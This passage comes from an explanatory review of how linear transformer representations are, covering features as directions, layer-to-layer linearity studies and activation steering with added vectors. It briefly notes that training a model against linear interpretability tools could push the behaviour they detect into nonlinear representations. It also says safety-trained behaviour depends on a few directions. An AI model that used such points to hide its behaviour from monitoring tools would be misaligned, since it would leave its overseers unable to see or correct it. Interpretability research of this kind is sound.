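The reply is fair, but it gives up the kind of linearity that gradient attacks use. The proposed test wouldn't show whether a network has that kind of linearity either, because adding two photographs produces an input far from both, while an attacker only needs the tangent approximation to hold for small changes to the input. Even an exactly affine function fails the test unless one first subtracts its constant.

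A commenter on the essay suggested why features might end up as directions. Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular and active features interfere with one another. Suppose that interference adds 0.1 to a feature's strength. A layer that reads the strength linearly is always off by 0.1, while one that squares it is off by 0.21 at a strength of 1 and 0.61 at a strength of 3. Linear readings are therefore more predictable when many features share the space.

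There is also evidence that some features are not directions. For example, some language models arrange the weekdays in a circle. Another commenter cited *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, which found that the encodings of concepts have nonlinear components. Erasing a concept with one nonlinear method left information that another could still extract. Millidge conceded that some representations must be nonlinear and put the linear share at roughly 90%, a number he described as completely uncalibrated.

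He also named the most serious weakness of his argument, which is that researchers mostly look for features with linear tools, so they would find linear features and miss nonlinear ones even if those were common. Training a model against such tools could make the problem worse by pushing the behaviour they detect into nonlinear representations.

### Measured linearity between layers

In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) measured how well a single matrix can predict the activations after a transformer block (Y) from those before it (X). They centred both sets of activations, scaled each to a total size of 1, and found the matrix A that brings XA closest to Y. The linearity score, which is 1 minus the remaining squared error, was about 0.99 in models including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM.

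Most of this score comes from the residual connection. Suppose a block adds a change one tenth as long as its input, and no linear map can predict anything about the change. The score is then 1 − 0.01/1.01, or 0.99, although the block's own contribution has a score of zero. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the contributions are small, and that the score drops significantly when they subtract each block's input. They also found that the score with the residual included falls during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on specific tasks raises the score of the contributions alone.

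A linear map could score 0.95 on a measure based on variance and still lose almost everything the model needs to predict the next word. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) found that just 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance in its activations after the fourth block. Keeping only the 8 largest dimensions in the middle blocks preserved about 95% of the variance but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, from 47 to 3,441.

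Salfati also measured how linear the blocks' contributions are without the residual. In Mistral 7B, a linear map explained 17% of the variance of the first block's contribution, 58% in the middle of the network and 93% in the last block. In GPT-2 the figure was about 95% throughout. Salfati seems to have computed these figures on the same 8,192 tokens used to fit the maps, which would inflate them, especially for Mistral, where the map predicts each output from 4,096 inputs.

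In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) tested only GPT-2's feed-forward blocks, using text that had not been used to fit the linear maps, and got very different results. The maps explained 99.6% of the variance in the third block and 22% in the ninth. The two studies measured different things, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but "GPT-2 is 95% linear" is clearly not a safe summary.

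How well a linear map fits also depends on the fitting method. An ordinary training run of 3,000 steps found a map that explained only 25% of the variance in GPT-2's second block, while the best possible linear map explains 95%. Training converges very slowly because the activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Whipp therefore solved for the best map directly, and *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) takes a similar approach.

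Whipp then put the linear maps into the running models. The table gives the share of variance explained, with the increase in perplexity in brackets:

| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.95 (+1.1) | 0.45 (+63) | 0.47 (+19) |
| Eleventh | 0.67 (+5.5) | 0.86 (+12) | 0.56 (+8.8) |

GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function, but different blocks are nearly linear in each. The activation function therefore doesn't determine how linear a trained block becomes, which weakens the argument that networks are nearly linear because their parts are. Simple products of inputs don't explain the nonlinear part of a block's output either. Whipp added a small layer that multiplies pairs of features, and in most blocks it explained less than one further percentage point of the variance. This was also true of many blocks in llama-160m, whose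 SwiGLU units multiply by design.

All these figures measure how well the best single linear map fits over many texts, not how well the tangent works at one text. For example, if x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best straight line explains none of the variance of x². But at x = 1, the tangent predicts that a step of 0.01 adds 0.02, and the true increase is 0.0201. A block that scores badly in the table could therefore still be locally linear around each text.

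The frozen map matches a model's output at one text. Golden (2025) says in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, another version of *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, that this map becomes extremely different a short distance away. Golden adds that this matters less for text because real inputs never lie between two embeddings.

### Adding a vector to the activations

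Anyone who can change a model's activations while it runs can use feature directions to change its behaviour. Suppose a later layer measures some property of the text as w·h, where h is the activation vector. Adding αv to h changes this measurement by αw·v, whatever the text. Residual connections carry the added vector forward to later blocks. If v is the direction for a concept, later layers respond as though the text contained more of that concept. Some of the behaviour that safety training produces also depends heavily on a few directions.

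The method can fail when the added vector v is so large that the rest of the text has little influence. For example, normalisation scales the activation vector (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8). Adding 5 to the first entry gives (0.89, 0.45) after normalisation, and adding 50 gives (0.997, 0.075). The second entry is still 4 before normalisation, but it now has almost no influence on later layers. Adding v can also change other features. If another feature's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with v, adding v at a strength of 10 moves that feature by 1.

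Later blocks also receive activations unlike those they were trained on. Salfati found a similar problem when replacing blocks with linear maps. Replacing Mistral's last block raised perplexity by only 1.71, but replacing five blocks one after another raised it by 151, and the share of variance explained fell from 94% to 60%. Errors accumulated, and each replacement changed the activations the next map received.

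Golden tried a related kind of steering in three models, using a matrix instead of a fixed vector. The method computes the matrix for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applies it to a new text, and mixes the result into the activations of a middle layer. Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. But Llama 3.1 8B, continuing a sentence about a trip to Arizona, invented a Grand Canyon hiking trail named after the bridge, and Gemma 3 12B invented a Broadway show. Golden presents these as pilot results. The matrix is nearly exact only for the phrase it came from, so its accuracy there can't explain why it works on other texts.

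Adding a vector works worst when the feature isn't a direction. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. The vector that moves Monday to Tuesday would move Friday to a point outside the circle, closest to Thursday. Moving every day forward by one requires a rotation, which adding a fixed vector can't produce.
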